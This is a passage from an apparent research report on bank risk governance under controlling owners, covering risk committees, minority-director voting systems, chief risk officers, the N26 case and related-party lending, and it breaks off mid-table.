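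An earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), reported strong evidence that banks became less risky after the law passed. Risk also fell at banks that already had risk committees, which suggests that something other than the new committees caused the decline, perhaps other parts of the law or the recovery from the crisis.

The researchers who interviewed the 14 chairs also analysed listed US banks from 2003 to 2018 and found a similar result. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks in their sample with more than $10 billion of assets had a risk committee. During 2007 and 2008, these 24 did no better than the rest on share price volatility, extreme daily losses or bad loans, and they had a lower return on assets. Banks that set up a committee in 2010 or later, when the law already required one, showed no significant change in risk or performance.

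By contrast, at banks that had set up a committee before 2010, when it was voluntary, the average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days fell, although the overall volatility of their shares rose. Expertise also seemed to matter. The researchers counted members as experts if, for example, they had served on another company's risk committee or been its finance chief. At banks with early committees, an increase in experts from none to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25 percent of assets. That is a large fall, given that bad loans averaged about 0.5 percent of assets at banks with committees in 2006. At banks that set up committees under the mandate, more expertise was associated with higher loan losses and higher profits.

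A bank that voluntarily sets up a risk committee and finds experts for it probably manages risk carefully in other ways, so the committee may be a sign of good management rather than its cause. A board may also use a committee to take more risk. If directors trust the bank's risk measurements, they may approve loans they once would have refused, and a better-run bank would then look no safer in the data. The researchers therefore also compared banks' Sharpe ratios, which divide a share's return above the risk-free interest rate by its volatility. Banks with early, expert committees had higher ratios, as one would expect if the committees had screened out risks that offered too little return.

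The chairs said they gathered information from risk staff, advised the CRO and kept in touch with regulators. But when asked how often their committee disagreed with management over risk policy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (the maximum), their answers averaged 1.7. Managers may settle disagreements before the meeting or anticipate what the committee will accept, but it is equally possible that committees rarely challenge management. Because the chairs agreed to be interviewed and were describing their own performance, their accounts are better evidence of what committees do than of how effective they are.

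Neither analysis followed the new committees through a banking crisis. Banks had until 2015 to form a committee, the data end in 2018, and in May of that year Congress raised the threshold for requiring one to $50 billion. A committee that prevented one disaster in 20 years would look useless in almost any three-year period. The findings are good evidence that requiring a committee does not noticeably change a mid-sized bank's everyday risk, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

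### Twelve African economies

Mashamba and Gani (2022), in *Risk Governance and Risk-Taking Behavior of Banks in Emerging Markets*, studied 41 listed commercial banks in 12 African economies from 2011 to 2020. Banks with a risk committee separate from the audit committee were riskier, although Mashamba and Gani had expected the opposite. Banks that trained their directors in risk management were also riskier, as were banks whose CRO sat on the board. Neither having a CRO nor having committee members with qualifications or experience in risk or finance made a significant difference.

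Mashamba and Gani suggest that governance that aligns managers with shareholders also leads managers to take more risk, because shareholders gain from it. This is the gambling account of ownership applied to a committee. The committee would notice if a cautious manager avoided risky loans that the owner wanted, so on this view the bank becomes riskier when the committee works as intended.

Another possibility is that riskier banks were more likely to set up committees, perhaps because their supervisors insisted. Mashamba and Gani tried to separate cause from effect with a statistical method that relies on each bank's own past values. This deals with some of the problem, but not with cases where a bank set up a committee because its directors saw trouble coming. With 41 banks in 12 economies, a few unusual banks could also strongly influence the result.

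The study notes that concentrated and often family ownership is common in emerging markets and makes it harder to keep ownership, board and management separate, but none of its hypotheses concerns the owner. It shows how committees were associated with risk in places where controlling owners are common, but not whether the owners explain that association.

### The missing test

The American results may not apply to controlled banks. Directors who depend on the owner may be less willing to object, so a risk committee could achieve even less than in the United States. It could also have more effect, if a powerful owner uses it to control the managers. Whether that made the bank safer would depend on the owner. A family with its fortune in the bank might use the committee to stop reckless lending, while an owner with little to lose might use it to encourage such lending.

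The American researchers who interviewed the chairs also measured board capture by the chief executive rather than by an owner. They used the share of directors who had joined the board after the current chief executive took office, because such directors may feel loyal to that executive. They found limited evidence that banks with a higher share were less likely to have set up a risk committee by 2006. At a bank that one family has controlled for 50 years, the equivalent share, of directors who joined under the current owner, would be 100 percent. The American data include little evidence of what a risk committee does at such a bank.

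A direct test would resemble the one that Laeven and Levine used for capital rules, in which the effect of a rule could vary with the owner's stake. For committees, it would have the form

risk = a × (committee) + b × (owner's votes) + c × (committee × owner's votes) + controls + error

The term a is the difference in risk associated with having a committee at a bank with no large owner, and c is how much that difference changes as the owner's votes increase. If c were positive, committees would be less protective, or more harmful, at banks with stronger owners. The American studies estimate something close to a. Mashamba and Gani estimate the average difference across banks with various owners. Bellardini and colleagues had data on both owners and committees, but used committee size only as a control variable. Abid and colleagues made one of the few attempts to study risk governance and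 ownership together, but their work on Asian banks mainly concerns state ownership.

Until someone estimates c for a large sample of banks, the case against relying on the committee rests mostly on its members' incentives. That argument is strong when the risk comes from the owner, but weak when it comes from a trader or lending officer whom the owner would also like to stop.

### Seats for the other shareholders

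If the committee is weak because the owner elects its members, one remedy is to let other shareholders elect some of them. The oldest way to do this is cumulative voting, which is common in Chile. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and shareholders can give all their votes to one candidate or divide them among several.

Suppose the bank has 100 shares, of which the owner holds 51 and the other shareholders hold 49. With 11 seats to fill, each share carries 11 votes, so the owner has 561 votes and the others have 539. If the others divide their votes equally among five candidates, each gets 107.8. To defeat any of the five, the owner would have to give seven candidates more than 107.8 votes each, which would take about 755 votes. The others can therefore be sure of five seats. They cannot force a sixth, because dividing 539 votes among six candidates gives each only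 89.8, and the owner can give six candidates 93.5 each.

In general, a group of shareholders can be sure of k seats out of n if it casts more than k / (n + 1) of the votes. For a board of 11:

| Seats the group can be sure of | Share of votes it needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 8.3% |
| 2 | More than 16.7% |
| 3 | More than 25.0% |
| 4 | More than 33.3% |
| 5 | More than 41.7% |
| 6 | More than 50.0% |

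These results require the other shareholders to vote and to coordinate. If they divide their votes equally among 11 candidates, each gets 49 votes, and the owner can defeat all 11 by giving 51 to each of their own candidates. If only half of them vote, they cast 24.5 of the 75.5 shares voted, or about 32 percent, which is enough for three seats. Shareholders with 15 percent of the votes can guarantee themselves one seat if the company's rules put all 11 up for election together, but none if the rules put up only three or four each year.

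Cumulative voting also allocates seats according to investors' votes rather than their share of the losses. Suppose a founder has 20 percent of the shares but 80 percent of the votes, because the founder's shares carry extra votes. The other investors bear 80 percent of the losses, but their 20 percent of the votes secures only two of the 11 seats. Cumulative voting therefore protects investors least at companies where the owner's share of the votes most exceeds the owner's share of the losses.

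Even with five seats, the other shareholders' directors are outvoted six to five, and the majority decides who sits on the risk committee. Bebchuk and Hamdani also warn that one investor with a large stake could elect a director whom most other investors dislike. They add that it can be hard to tell afterwards which directors the outside investors elected, and therefore which to trust with a deal between the company and its owner.

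Italy uses slate voting, in which shareholders choose between lists of candidates. Any shareholder above a minimum stake, which can be no higher than 2.5 percent, may propose a list. The list with the most votes supplies most of the board, but at least one director must come from the most popular minority list. That list must have no direct or indirect link with the winning one, which prevents the owner from entering both. A shareholder with a few percent of the votes can win a seat if no other minority list does better. But according to a 2013 study that Bebchuk and Hamdani cite, shareholders propose a minority list in only 40 percent of elections.

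Other systems give outside investors a veto. Bebchuk and Hamdani compare them by asking who decides when a director first joins the board, seeks another term or faces removal:

| System | First election | Re-election | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, usual rule | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| United Kingdom, 2014 listing rules | Both must agree | Both must agree | Owner |
| Italy, at least one seat | Other investors | New vote on lists | Owner |
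| Israel, at least two seats | Both must agree | Other investors | Both must agree |
| American Stock Exchange, 1976 rules, a quarter of seats | Other investors | Other investors | Other investors |

The American Stock Exchange applied its rules to companies with two classes of shares and dropped them in the mid-1980s, although the New York Times Company still had such an arrangement decades later. The British veto is weaker than it appears in the table. If the owner and the other shareholders disagree about a candidate, the company can hold a second vote after 90 days, which needs only a simple majority of all shares.

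Bebchuk and Hamdani propose a few "enhanced-independence" directors who answer to outside investors. They favour giving those investors at least a veto at every stage. They also set out a stronger version, close to the Israeli system, in which the owner and the other investors must both approve a new director, but the other investors alone decide on re-election. The owner can then block an unqualified candidate but cannot punish a director for objecting. Hamdani chaired the government committee that recommended such reforms in Israel, and Bebchuk advised it.

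Investors with small stakes may not bother to use these powers. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite research by Hamdani and Yishay Yafeh, who found that institutional investors in Israel did not vote in director elections even when the law let them veto the owner's candidates. The owner also knows far more than other investors do about how a director has behaved in the boardroom. Still, a director who could lose the other investors' support has some reason to consider their interests, unlike an ordinary independent director at a controlled company.

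The proposal covers only decisions on which the owner's interests conflict with those of other investors, such as a deal between the company and its owner. Bebchuk and Hamdani want the special directors to have the main say on these decisions but no special role in others, so that the owner can still set the company's strategy. Pacces, in *Controlling the corporate controllers misbehaviour*, likewise recommends that other shareholders choose only a minority of the independent directors and that these directors deal only with such conflicts. At a bank, the proposal would not cover the decision to double the property loans. The special directors could stop the bank from overpaying for the owner's building, but they would have no more say than the other directors over how much risk it takes.

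### Minority directors at European banks

Barry, Lepetit and colleagues (2022), in *Implications for Bank Risk When Directors Are Related to Minority Shareholders*, tested whether minority directors, those with ties to shareholders other than the controlling owner, affect a bank's risk. Their sample covers listed banks in 16 western European countries from 2003 to 2017, with 103 banks in the final year. They treated a bank as controlled if any shareholder held more than 5 percent of the shares. That threshold is low, but the largest owner held about 41 percent on average, and the results were similar with a threshold of 10 percent.

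Barry and colleagues counted a director as a minority director if the director was a smaller shareholder, worked for one, or shared an uncommon surname with one. Most minority directors worked for a smaller shareholder. About two thirds of the banks had at least one minority director, and at those banks minority directors filled 23 percent of the seats on average. Barry and colleagues could not see who had nominated these directors, so the owner may have chosen some of them.

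Banks where minority directors had a stronger presence had less volatile share prices and a higher distance to default. Distance to default resembles the z-score but uses market prices to estimate how far a bank's assets could fall before they no longer covered its debts. Bad loans and the riskiness of assets under international capital rules did not differ significantly. The share of directors that banks described as independent was not significantly associated with risk, so ties to minority shareholders seem to matter more than formal independence.

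Both of the measures that improved depend on share prices. Barry and colleagues also found that banks with minority directors had higher market valuations, perhaps because investors trusted the owner not to take money out. A higher share price increases the distance to default even if the bank's loans stay the same. Some of the apparent safety may therefore reflect investors' confidence, although that confidence also makes it easier for the bank to raise equity when it needs it.

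Owners may also decide whether to accept minority directors. Tran (2021), in *Les déterminants de la présence d'administrateurs minoritaires dans les banques*, found that minority directors were more common at European banks whose large shareholders had more votes, and that owners favoured them at banks that outsiders found hard to understand. Barry and colleagues studied a longer period and found no relation between minority directors and the largest owner's votes. They tried to correct for owners' choice of whether to accept minority directors by matching banks with similar characteristics and by using a method like Mashamba and Gani's. Neither method can rule out that honest owners both welcome minority directors and run safer banks.

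The conditions under which minority directors went with lower risk changed from one version of the study to the next:

| Version | Main result on risk | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 draft | No increase | Ties to active institutional investors, the size of their holdings, strength of supervision |
| Undated working paper | Lower risk | Financial expertise and a decisive position on the board |
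| Published in 2022 | Lower risk | Financial expertise or a career reason to protect their reputation, in countries with weaker shareholder protection |

In the working paper, *Examining the impact on risk when directors are related to minority shareholders*, the effect of minority directors depends on their holding a decisive position on the board. In the published version, it makes no difference whether they chair the board or sit on the audit committee. The 2020 draft by Barry and colleagues emphasises higher market valuations and reports only that risk did not increase. Different methods can produce different conditions, but a condition that disappears between drafts is a poor basis for a rule about which directors a bank should appoint. The finding that minority directors did not make banks riskier appears in all three versions and deserves more confidence.

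Barry and colleagues had thought that risk might rise. Minority investors often spread their money over many companies, so they may be willing to take more risk than the owner. In the earlier example of the safe asset and the gamble, an investor with a tenth of the shares gains 0.8 on average if the bank gambles. A director who acted in that investor's interest would vote for the gamble, at the deposit insurer's expense.

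One reason risk did not rise may be that the directors were protecting their own interests. The association with lower risk held only at banks where at least one minority director later gained a seat on another company's board. Barry and colleagues suggest that such directors avoid dangerous bets because a bank failure would damage their careers. If so, they are cautious for much the same reason as a salaried manager, and investors who wanted more risk could replace them with bolder directors.

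The other explanation is that minority directors reduce extraction, which would leave the bank with more equity even if it made the same loans. This would explain why the distance to default improved while bad loans did not change, why market valuations were higher, and why the association appeared only in countries with weaker legal protection for shareholders. But less extraction should also raise reported profits, and Barry and colleagues found no effect on return on assets.

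They assume that the other shareholders want more risk than the owner does, and therefore conclude that minority directors do not resolve the disagreement between them. Depositors may still benefit if the owner takes less out of the bank, but they have no vote under any of these systems. If the owner and the other shareholders all want to double the property loans, a director the other shareholders elected has no reason to object on the depositors' behalf except duty and concern for their own reputation.

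## The chief risk officer at a founder-run bank

The chief risk officer (CRO) works at the bank every day, while directors on the risk committee meet only a few times a year. A CRO can therefore learn of the business side's plan to double property lending while it is still a draft, and press for changes before it reaches the board. But the CRO is also an employee, with more to lose from a quarrel than a director who has another career. Whether a CRO can safely object depends largely on who can hire and dismiss them.

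### What gives a CRO power

Appointment probably matters most, because someone who picks an agreeable CRO never needs to dismiss one, and the later safeguards protect a person who would not have objected anyway. The Basel Committee therefore wants the board or its risk committee to approve the choice. In Switzerland, according to KPMG's *FINMA circular 2017 01 corporate governance banks*, the board appoints and removes both the chief executive and the CRO, so the CRO does not formally owe the job to the chief executive.

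Pay affects a CRO's motives and standing. A CRO whose bonus grows with the loan book loses money by opposing a loan. Colleagues may ignore objections from a CRO who earns far less than the head of lending.

Direct access to the board lets the CRO raise concerns without going through the executives. A veto works faster but applies to fewer decisions. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common guidance for supervisors in the European Union, allows banks to let the head of risk veto decisions made below board level, such as a single loan or a limit. The bank must define the veto's scope and how others can appeal. A CRO with this power might stop a loan to one developer but could not stop the board from doubling the bank's lending to all developers.

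These powers are worth little if the chief executive can dismiss a CRO for using them. Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive therefore forbids a bank to remove its head of risk without prior approval from the board "in its supervisory function", meaning the supervisory board or, at a bank with a single board, the non-executive directors. The article also gives the head of risk direct access to these directors. A 2024 amendment extended the protection against removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit. The EBA's guidelines on internal governance repeat the rule and add that a significant bank should promptly tell its supervisor about a removal and the main reasons for it.

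Suppose a hired chief executive wants to double the property loans, and the CRO objects. The chief executive needs the directors' approval to remove the CRO, and asking for it alerts them to the dispute and gives the CRO a chance to explain the objection. Because the directors do not owe their seats to the chief executive, they can keep the CRO and may even consider replacing the chief executive. A chief executive who foresees this will often find it safer to compromise on the loans. The approval rule can therefore protect a CRO for years without the directors ever having to refuse a request.

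A founder with 51 percent of the votes needs the directors' approval to remove the chief risk officer (CRO), but can replace directors who refuse and then ask their successors. The rule therefore only delays the removal by a few months and causes the founder some embarrassment. It still helps the supervisor, who learns that the founder wanted to remove the CRO and can ask why.

German company law protects a CRO who sits on the management board a little better, because the supervisory board can dismiss a member early only for good cause. But a vote of no confidence at the shareholder meeting normally counts as good cause, and a founder with a majority can win that vote alone.

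A founder can also weaken the CRO's role without firing anyone. The founder can offer a generous settlement to a CRO who resigns, leave the post empty, or bring a plan to the board before the risk staff have time to study it. The CRO also knows that the founder will probably still be there in a few years, when a hired chief executive might have left.

A founder's control may strengthen the CRO when the founder dislikes the risk in question. At a widely held bank, a trader who loses an argument with the CRO can try the chief executive or a friendly director. At a founder-run bank, the trader has nobody left to appeal to if the founder backs the CRO.

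### American banks in the 2008 crisis

The best-known study of CROs tries to measure how much power they have. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2013, examined 72 listed US banking groups that held 78 percent of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. They read the groups' annual filings for 1994 to 2009 and built a risk management index from six facts about each bank in each year:

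| Component | What it measures | Average over all banks and years |
|---|---|---|
| CRO present | The bank has an officer responsible for risk across the whole group | 80.6% |
| Executive rank | The CRO is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| Top pay | The CRO is one of the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Relative pay | The CRO's pay without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
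| Committee experience | At least one independent director on the risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% |
| Committee activity | The risk committee met more often than the average for all the banks | 43.9% |

The index is a weighted sum of the six components, after putting them on a common scale:

index = w₁ × (CRO present) + w₂ × (executive rank) + … + w₆ × (committee activity)

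Ellul and Yerramilli set the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the weights that capture as much as possible of the variation the components share. These weights are the eigenvector of the components' correlation matrix that has the largest eigenvalue. They recalculated the weights every year, using only that year's data. The method avoids arbitrary judgments about which component matters most, but a large weight means only that a component tends to be correlated with the others, not that it makes a bank safer.

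Relative pay was the hardest component to measure, because US companies have to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives. When the CRO was not among them, Ellul and Yerramilli took the fifth-highest-paid executive's pay as a percentage of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. If that executive earned 30 percent as much as the chief executive, they put the CRO at 29 percent, even if the true figure was 10 percent. This makes weak CROs look stronger than they were, so it should hide an effect of CRO power rather than create a false one.

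Banks with a higher average index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, a higher return on assets and higher stock returns over the next two years. Ellul and Yerramilli define tail risk as a bank's average loss on its worst 5 percent of trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a bank that raised its index also tended to have lower tail risk the following year. This compares each bank with itself, so permanent differences between banks cannot explain the result.

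The result is more encouraging than the findings on US risk committees in the same crisis. One reason may be that Ellul and Yerramilli measured the CRO's rank and pay and the committee's activity, not just whether a bank had them. By 2008 every bank in their sample had a CRO, including the banks that did badly.

A cautious bank might both take less risk and give its CRO a high rank, without the CRO having much effect. To examine this possibility, Ellul and Yerramilli looked at how banks responded to Russia's financial crisis in 1998. The banks with the most tail risk that year had weaker risk controls than other banks from 1999 to 2009. If banks learned from their losses, these banks should have strengthened their controls the most, but they did not catch up. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed and shapes its controls.

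At a founder-run bank, the attitude to risk probably comes from the founder. A cautious founder might hire a senior CRO and avoid dangerous loans, while a bold one might do neither. The index would then predict which bank survived, but raising the CRO's salary at the bold founder's bank would not save it. Ellul and Yerramilli used instrumental variables and a model that allows for each bank's past risk to test whether changes in banks' attitudes could explain their results. They concluded that such changes could not fully explain them, but accepted that both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

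They also found that banks whose chief executive had held the job for longer had a lower index. A long-serving chief executive may have enough influence to keep the CRO's rank and pay down, or the directors may trust a familiar chief executive and see less need for a strong CRO. Either explanation could apply to founders, who often stay longer than other chief executives.

The index does not measure whether the CRO is protected from dismissal, has a veto or has access to the board. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid studied board access in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012), using data on up to 372 US banks. Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had higher stock returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance mostly did not predict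 better performance.

This supports the Basel Committee's emphasis on direct access. But the banks had chosen their own reporting lines, and boards that wanted to hear from the CRO may have been more careful in other ways. Aebi and colleagues measured results for shareholders rather than depositors, though the two groups' interests are closer in a crisis because smaller losses leave more equity to protect depositors.

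Both studies cover US banks around the 2008 crisis, and large US banks rarely have a controlling owner. A chief risk officer who reported to the board was therefore usually reporting to people the chief executive could not remove alone. At a bank whose founder elects the directors, a risk officer who reports to the board still answers indirectly to the founder, so neither study shows that reporting to the board would help there.

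Later studies are less favourable to CROs. In their tests of the US mandate, which covered CROs as well as committees, Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly found no significant change in risk. *Risk Governance*, Afaneh's 2023 doctoral thesis, examined 241 US commercial banks from 2016 to 2019. Having a CRO made no significant difference to credit, regulatory or insolvency risk, and was associated with weaker financial performance.

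In Afaneh's data, banks with more powerful CROs had higher credit risk. Afaneh takes this to mean that powerful CROs manage credit better, but it could equally mean that banks with riskier loans appoint more senior CROs. The result does not clearly contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, whose main results concern extreme losses and a period that includes a crisis. Afaneh's data, like the data on the committee mandate, include no banking crisis.

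Afaneh also found that banks had lower credit risk when their CRO had been in the post longer. An experienced CRO may know better where the bank's problems are. But banks with few bad loans have less reason to replace a CRO, so a long tenure may be a result of low risk. None of these studies tests whether a CRO has less effect at a founder-controlled bank.

### N26 and its founders

N26, a founder-run, app-based bank in Berlin, was in conflict with its supervisor for several years. Valentin Stalf and Maximilian Tayenthal founded the bank and were its co-chief executives until 2025. In August of that year they still held almost 20 percent of the shares between them, according to Finextra's *N26 co-founder Stalf leaves CEO role after investor row*. Finance Magnates' *BaFin Pressure and Investor Disputes Drive N26 Joint CEO Valentin Stalf* reported that they also had special voting rights that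 let them veto major decisions. They could not outvote the other investors with their shares alone, so N26 is a milder case than a bank whose founder has 51 percent of the votes.

In its first order, announced in *N26 GmbH* (2019), the German financial supervisor BaFin told N26 to clear backlogs in its computerised monitoring, write down its procedures and recheck some customers' identities. In *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021), BaFin ordered further work against money laundering and appointed a special commissioner to monitor the bank's progress.

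In October 2021, BaFin restricted N26's growth, which it said had caused the shortcomings in the bank's management of IT and outsourcing risks. It capped new customers at 50,000 a month and mortgage exposures at 500 million euros, and assigned a special commissioner to monitor this order too. BaFin explained that slower growth would let the bank put more resources into checking customers and transactions.

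A bank's own board is supposed to set risk limits like these. A CRO could have proposed them, but the bank's strategy was to grow, so the founders who led it would have had little reason to agree. The supervisor could impose the limits without the founders' agreement.

BaFin raised the cap to 60,000 new customers a month in 2023 and removed it about a year later. According to *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden* (Hesse, 2026), N26 gained almost a million customers in 2025. The original cap would have allowed at most 600,000. N26's mortgage loans grew by 61 percent that year, to 1.96 billion euros, almost four times BaFin's limit in 2021.

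By then BaFin had found new problems. After a special audit in 2024 and a review of that year's accounts, it concluded that N26 lacked a proper business organisation. Bloomberg Government's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reported that BaFin named "serious deficiencies, particularly in risk and complaint management". The bank had already spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls. Perhaps nobody had enough authority to make the business side change, or perhaps the bank grew faster than its controls could improve.

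On paper, N26's risk function was close to what the Basel Committee recommends, except that the supervisory board had a single committee for audit and risk. The group's annual report for 2025, *Zusammengefasster Lagebericht und Konzernabschluss*, describes three lines of defence and a CRO who sits on the management board. At the end of the year the CRO was responsible for risk, compliance, money-laundering reports, information security and outsourcing, but not for any business that earned revenue. The supervisory board received a risk report every quarter.

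The same report lists who held each post and when. Together with the news coverage, it gives this sequence for 2025:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | Carina Kozole leaves the management board and the post of CRO |
| 19 August | N26 announces that Stalf will step down as co-chief executive |
| 1 September | Marcus Mosen, until then chair of the supervisory board, becomes co-chief executive |
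| 12 September | Stalf leaves the management board |
| October | N26 stops making new mortgage loans in the Netherlands because of BaFin's measures |
| 13 November | Three new members join the supervisory board, which now has six |
| 1 December | Jochen Klöpper becomes CRO |
| 15 December | BaFin announces a new special monitor, extra capital requirements and business restrictions |
| 31 December | Tayenthal leaves the management board |

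N26 lists no CRO on the management board for the four months between Kozole and Klöpper. During that time the bank changed one of its chief executives and half of its supervisory board, and stopped the lending that had grown fastest. Somebody else may have covered the CRO's duties, and a gap of this length is not unique to founder-run banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which no founder controlled, had no permanent CRO for about eight months in 2022, the year before it failed. Still, N26's management board had no CRO in those four months who could have brought about the founders' departure.

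The immediate pressure came from investors, some of whom urged both founders to step down after BaFin criticised the bank's controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *N26 Co-CEO Stalf to Leave Role After Investors Push for Change* (2025). They included participants in a funding round led by Third Point Ventures and Coatue Management. PYMNTS's *N26 Faces Leadership Overhaul Amid Regulator Pressure*, citing the Financial Times, reports that under the terms being discussed, Stalf would leave by 1 September and Tayenthal by the end of the year. Both would give up their special voting rights, and some investors would accept lower returns in exchange.

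The founders left on roughly those dates. N26 first announced that Tayenthal would stay on as a chief executive and that Stalf would join the supervisory board, but the annual report does not list Stalf as a member in 2025. A seat there would have given a founder a vote on any future dismissal of the CRO.

The veto was valuable enough that investors with about four fifths of the shares had to offer something in return to the two people who owned the rest. Founders with a majority of the votes could have refused any offer.

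The investors might not have acted without the supervisor. Finextra reported that BaFin had told N26 it planned to issue formal warnings to two members of the management board and install another monitor. Under German banking law, a warning is often the step before BaFin demands a manager's removal. The earlier cap had also shown investors that a dispute with the supervisor could hold back the growth they had invested in. They had good reason to want BaFin satisfied, whether or not they wanted the bank to take less risk. At Yes Bank in India, by contrast, the central bank itself ended the founder's time as chief executive.

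The CRO's contribution is harder to judge because a CRO's warnings are normally confidential. Kozole may have raised the same problems with the founders or helped the auditors find them. The published record shows only that having a CRO on the management board did not prevent a second round of serious findings about risk management. It does not show whether the founders overruled the CRO, the CRO missed the problems, or the bank was fixing them too slowly.

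Under EU law, the supervisory board protects the CRO from dismissal. In March 2025, BaFin fined N26 €15,000 for not reporting that its supervisory board had improperly approved a loan to an executive, according to Banking Dive (2025). Although the fine was small, a board that mishandles a loan to an executive may not be a reliable ally for a CRO in a dispute with that executive.

An outsider, Mike Dargan, has run the bank since April 2026. The supervisory board chose him, then an executive at the Swiss bank UBS, subject to BaFin's approval (Nemitz, 2025, *N26 appoints Mike Dargan as new CEO*). Klöpper therefore works under a hired chief executive, the situation for which the rules on CROs were designed. In an interview in November 2026, Dargan said he received weekly reports on the bank's progress in fixing its deficiencies. BaFin had found about 40 serious ones, Hesse writes. Dargan would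 not say whether BaFin's monitor was still at the bank. He plans to at least double the number of customers, from about six million, by 2030.

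## Loans to the owner and the attempt to ring-fence the bank

Unlike the property developers in the earlier examples, some borrowers are companies that the bank's owner controls. The owner can then gain from a loan even if the bank is never repaid. Supervisors call this related-party lending, a term that covers loans to a bank's owners, its directors and companies they control. They regulate it more tightly than ordinary risk-taking, setting numerical limits and barring directors with an interest in a loan from taking part in the decision.

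Suppose a family controls a bank and a hotel company, and the hotel company needs money. The simplest solution is a loan from the bank. The bank can also buy the hotel company's bonds. Lending to a second bank that buys them makes the link harder to see. Or the bank's branches can sell the bonds to depositors who want a higher rate than a savings account pays. The bank's accounts then show no claim on the family, and the depositors carry the risk. But because the bank sold them the bonds, it may have to compensate them or lose their deposits if the hotel company fails.

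Such lending can be good for a bank, because a banker who helps run the borrower knows its business better than an outside lender could. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux argued that in New England after the American Revolution, when banks had little reliable information about anyone, lending to insiders may have been safer than lending to strangers. The rules therefore allow related-party loans but are meant to ensure that the bank makes them on the same terms as other loans.

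### The controls and the Basel limits

The Basel Committee sets out controls on a bank's dealings with its related parties in its core principles for bank supervision, last revised in 2024. The bank must first identify these parties. They include its major shareholders, directors and senior managers, anyone who controls it, their close relatives, and the businesses in which any of them has an interest. They also include beneficial owners, who ultimately own shares that someone else holds for them. The controls cover guarantees, leases, service contracts and property sales as well as loans.

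Related parties may not receive better terms than other customers. The board must approve large transactions with them and large write-offs of their debts in advance, and directors with a conflict of interest may not take part in the decision. The bank must track its total exposure to them through an independent review, and the supervisor must regularly examine that total and any large individual transactions.

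The rules on large exposures set the main numerical limit. A bank's exposure to one borrower or one group of connected borrowers may not exceed 25 percent of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity. Borrowers are connected if one controls the other, or if the failure of one would probably cause the other to fail. A country can limit loans to related parties, require collateral for them or deduct them from the bank's capital. If it sets only a combined limit for all related parties, that limit must be at least as strict as the one for a single borrower. The Basel Committee restored this requirement in the 2024 revision.

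A bank with 8 billion euros of Tier 1 capital could therefore lend the family's companies 2 billion. If they repaid nothing, the bank would lose a quarter of its capital and probably survive. But if the family hid the connections between five of its companies, each could borrow 2 billion, and their combined debt of 10 billion would exceed the bank's capital. The limit works only if the bank and its supervisor know which borrowers are connected.

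At the end of 2013, Bulgaria's Corporate Commercial Bank reported exposures to related parties equal to 3.9 percent of its capital base. It collapsed the following June, and the figure rose to 33.5 percent after auditors reclassified a large exposure to the main shareholder. The World Bank (2023), which describes this case, also reviewed assessments of 47 countries from 2012 to 2019. About 20 were materially non-compliant with the principle on related parties and two more were non-compliant, the second-worst result for any of the 29 core principles. The most common fault was a legal definition of related parties that left out some people or companies, such as certain relatives, indirect owners or foreign subsidiaries.

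### What happened to related loans in Mexico

In *Related Lending* (2002), La Porta, López-de-Silanes and Zamarripa compared loans to related and unrelated borrowers at 17 Mexican banks that held 93 percent of the banking system's assets. Mexico had sold its state-owned banks by 1992, mostly to families that already owned industrial companies. A currency crisis began in December 1994, and most of the banks failed or changed hands. Zamarripa worked at the country's banking supervisor, which gave the researchers unusually detailed data. They listed each bank's 300 largest loans, took a random sample of about 90 borrowers per bank, and followed their loans until the end of 1999.

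Mexican banks already had some of the controls. Related loans could not exceed 20 percent of a bank's loan portfolio, and the board had to approve the larger ones. But the law did not stop interested directors from voting. At Banco Serfin, the third-largest bank, 11 of the 44 directors were related to each other by blood or marriage, and related parties received 12 of the 20 largest loans to the private sector.

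La Porta and colleagues built a simple model of how such an owner would behave. They assume that the owner's company can avoid repaying its loan, but that the owner then loses the bank. Suppose that the owner holds 30 percent of the bank and all of a company that owes it 20 million dollars. In a good year the bank's shares are worth 100 million if the company repays, so the owner has the company pay the 20 million to keep a stake worth 30 million. In a recession other borrowers default, and the shares are worth only 40 million even if the company repays. The owner's stake is then worth 12 million, less than the loan, so the company defaults too and adds to the bank's losses.

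The model also predicts how much the owner will borrow. The owner keeps shifting loans from strangers to the company until, for the last dollar,

β × φ′(L) = α × (R_U − R_R) + β × R_R

Here α and β are the owner's shares of the bank and the company, and φ′(L) is the part of the last dollar lent that reaches the company after the cost of arranging the loan so that the bank cannot recover it. R_U is the average amount that strangers repay per dollar lent, and R_R is the average amount that the company repays. The left side is the owner's gain. The right side is the owner's share of the income the bank gives up, plus the owner's share of what the company expects to repay.

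An owner at the top of a pyramid might have 13 percent of a bank's cash-flow rights and own all of a company that borrows from it. Borrowers owe $1.10 for each dollar lent. In a bad year, unrelated borrowers repay $0.95 and the owner's company repays nothing. If the chance of a bad year is 20 percent, the owner will keep lending to the company until arranging the loan wastes more than 10 cents of the last dollar. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the owner will tolerate a waste of 39 cents. At that chance, an owner with 51 percent of the cash-flow rights would tolerate only 21 cents. The model therefore predicts that related lending will surge before a crisis, especially where the owner's control rights far exceed their cash-flow rights.

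This is roughly what happened. At the banks that later failed or changed hands, related parties had 14 percent of the large loans at the end of 1993. By the time control changed, their share had risen by 13 percentage points, almost all of it in the final year. At the banks that survived, it rose by only 3 points. Related borrowers also got better terms and repaid less:

| | Unrelated borrowers | Related borrowers |
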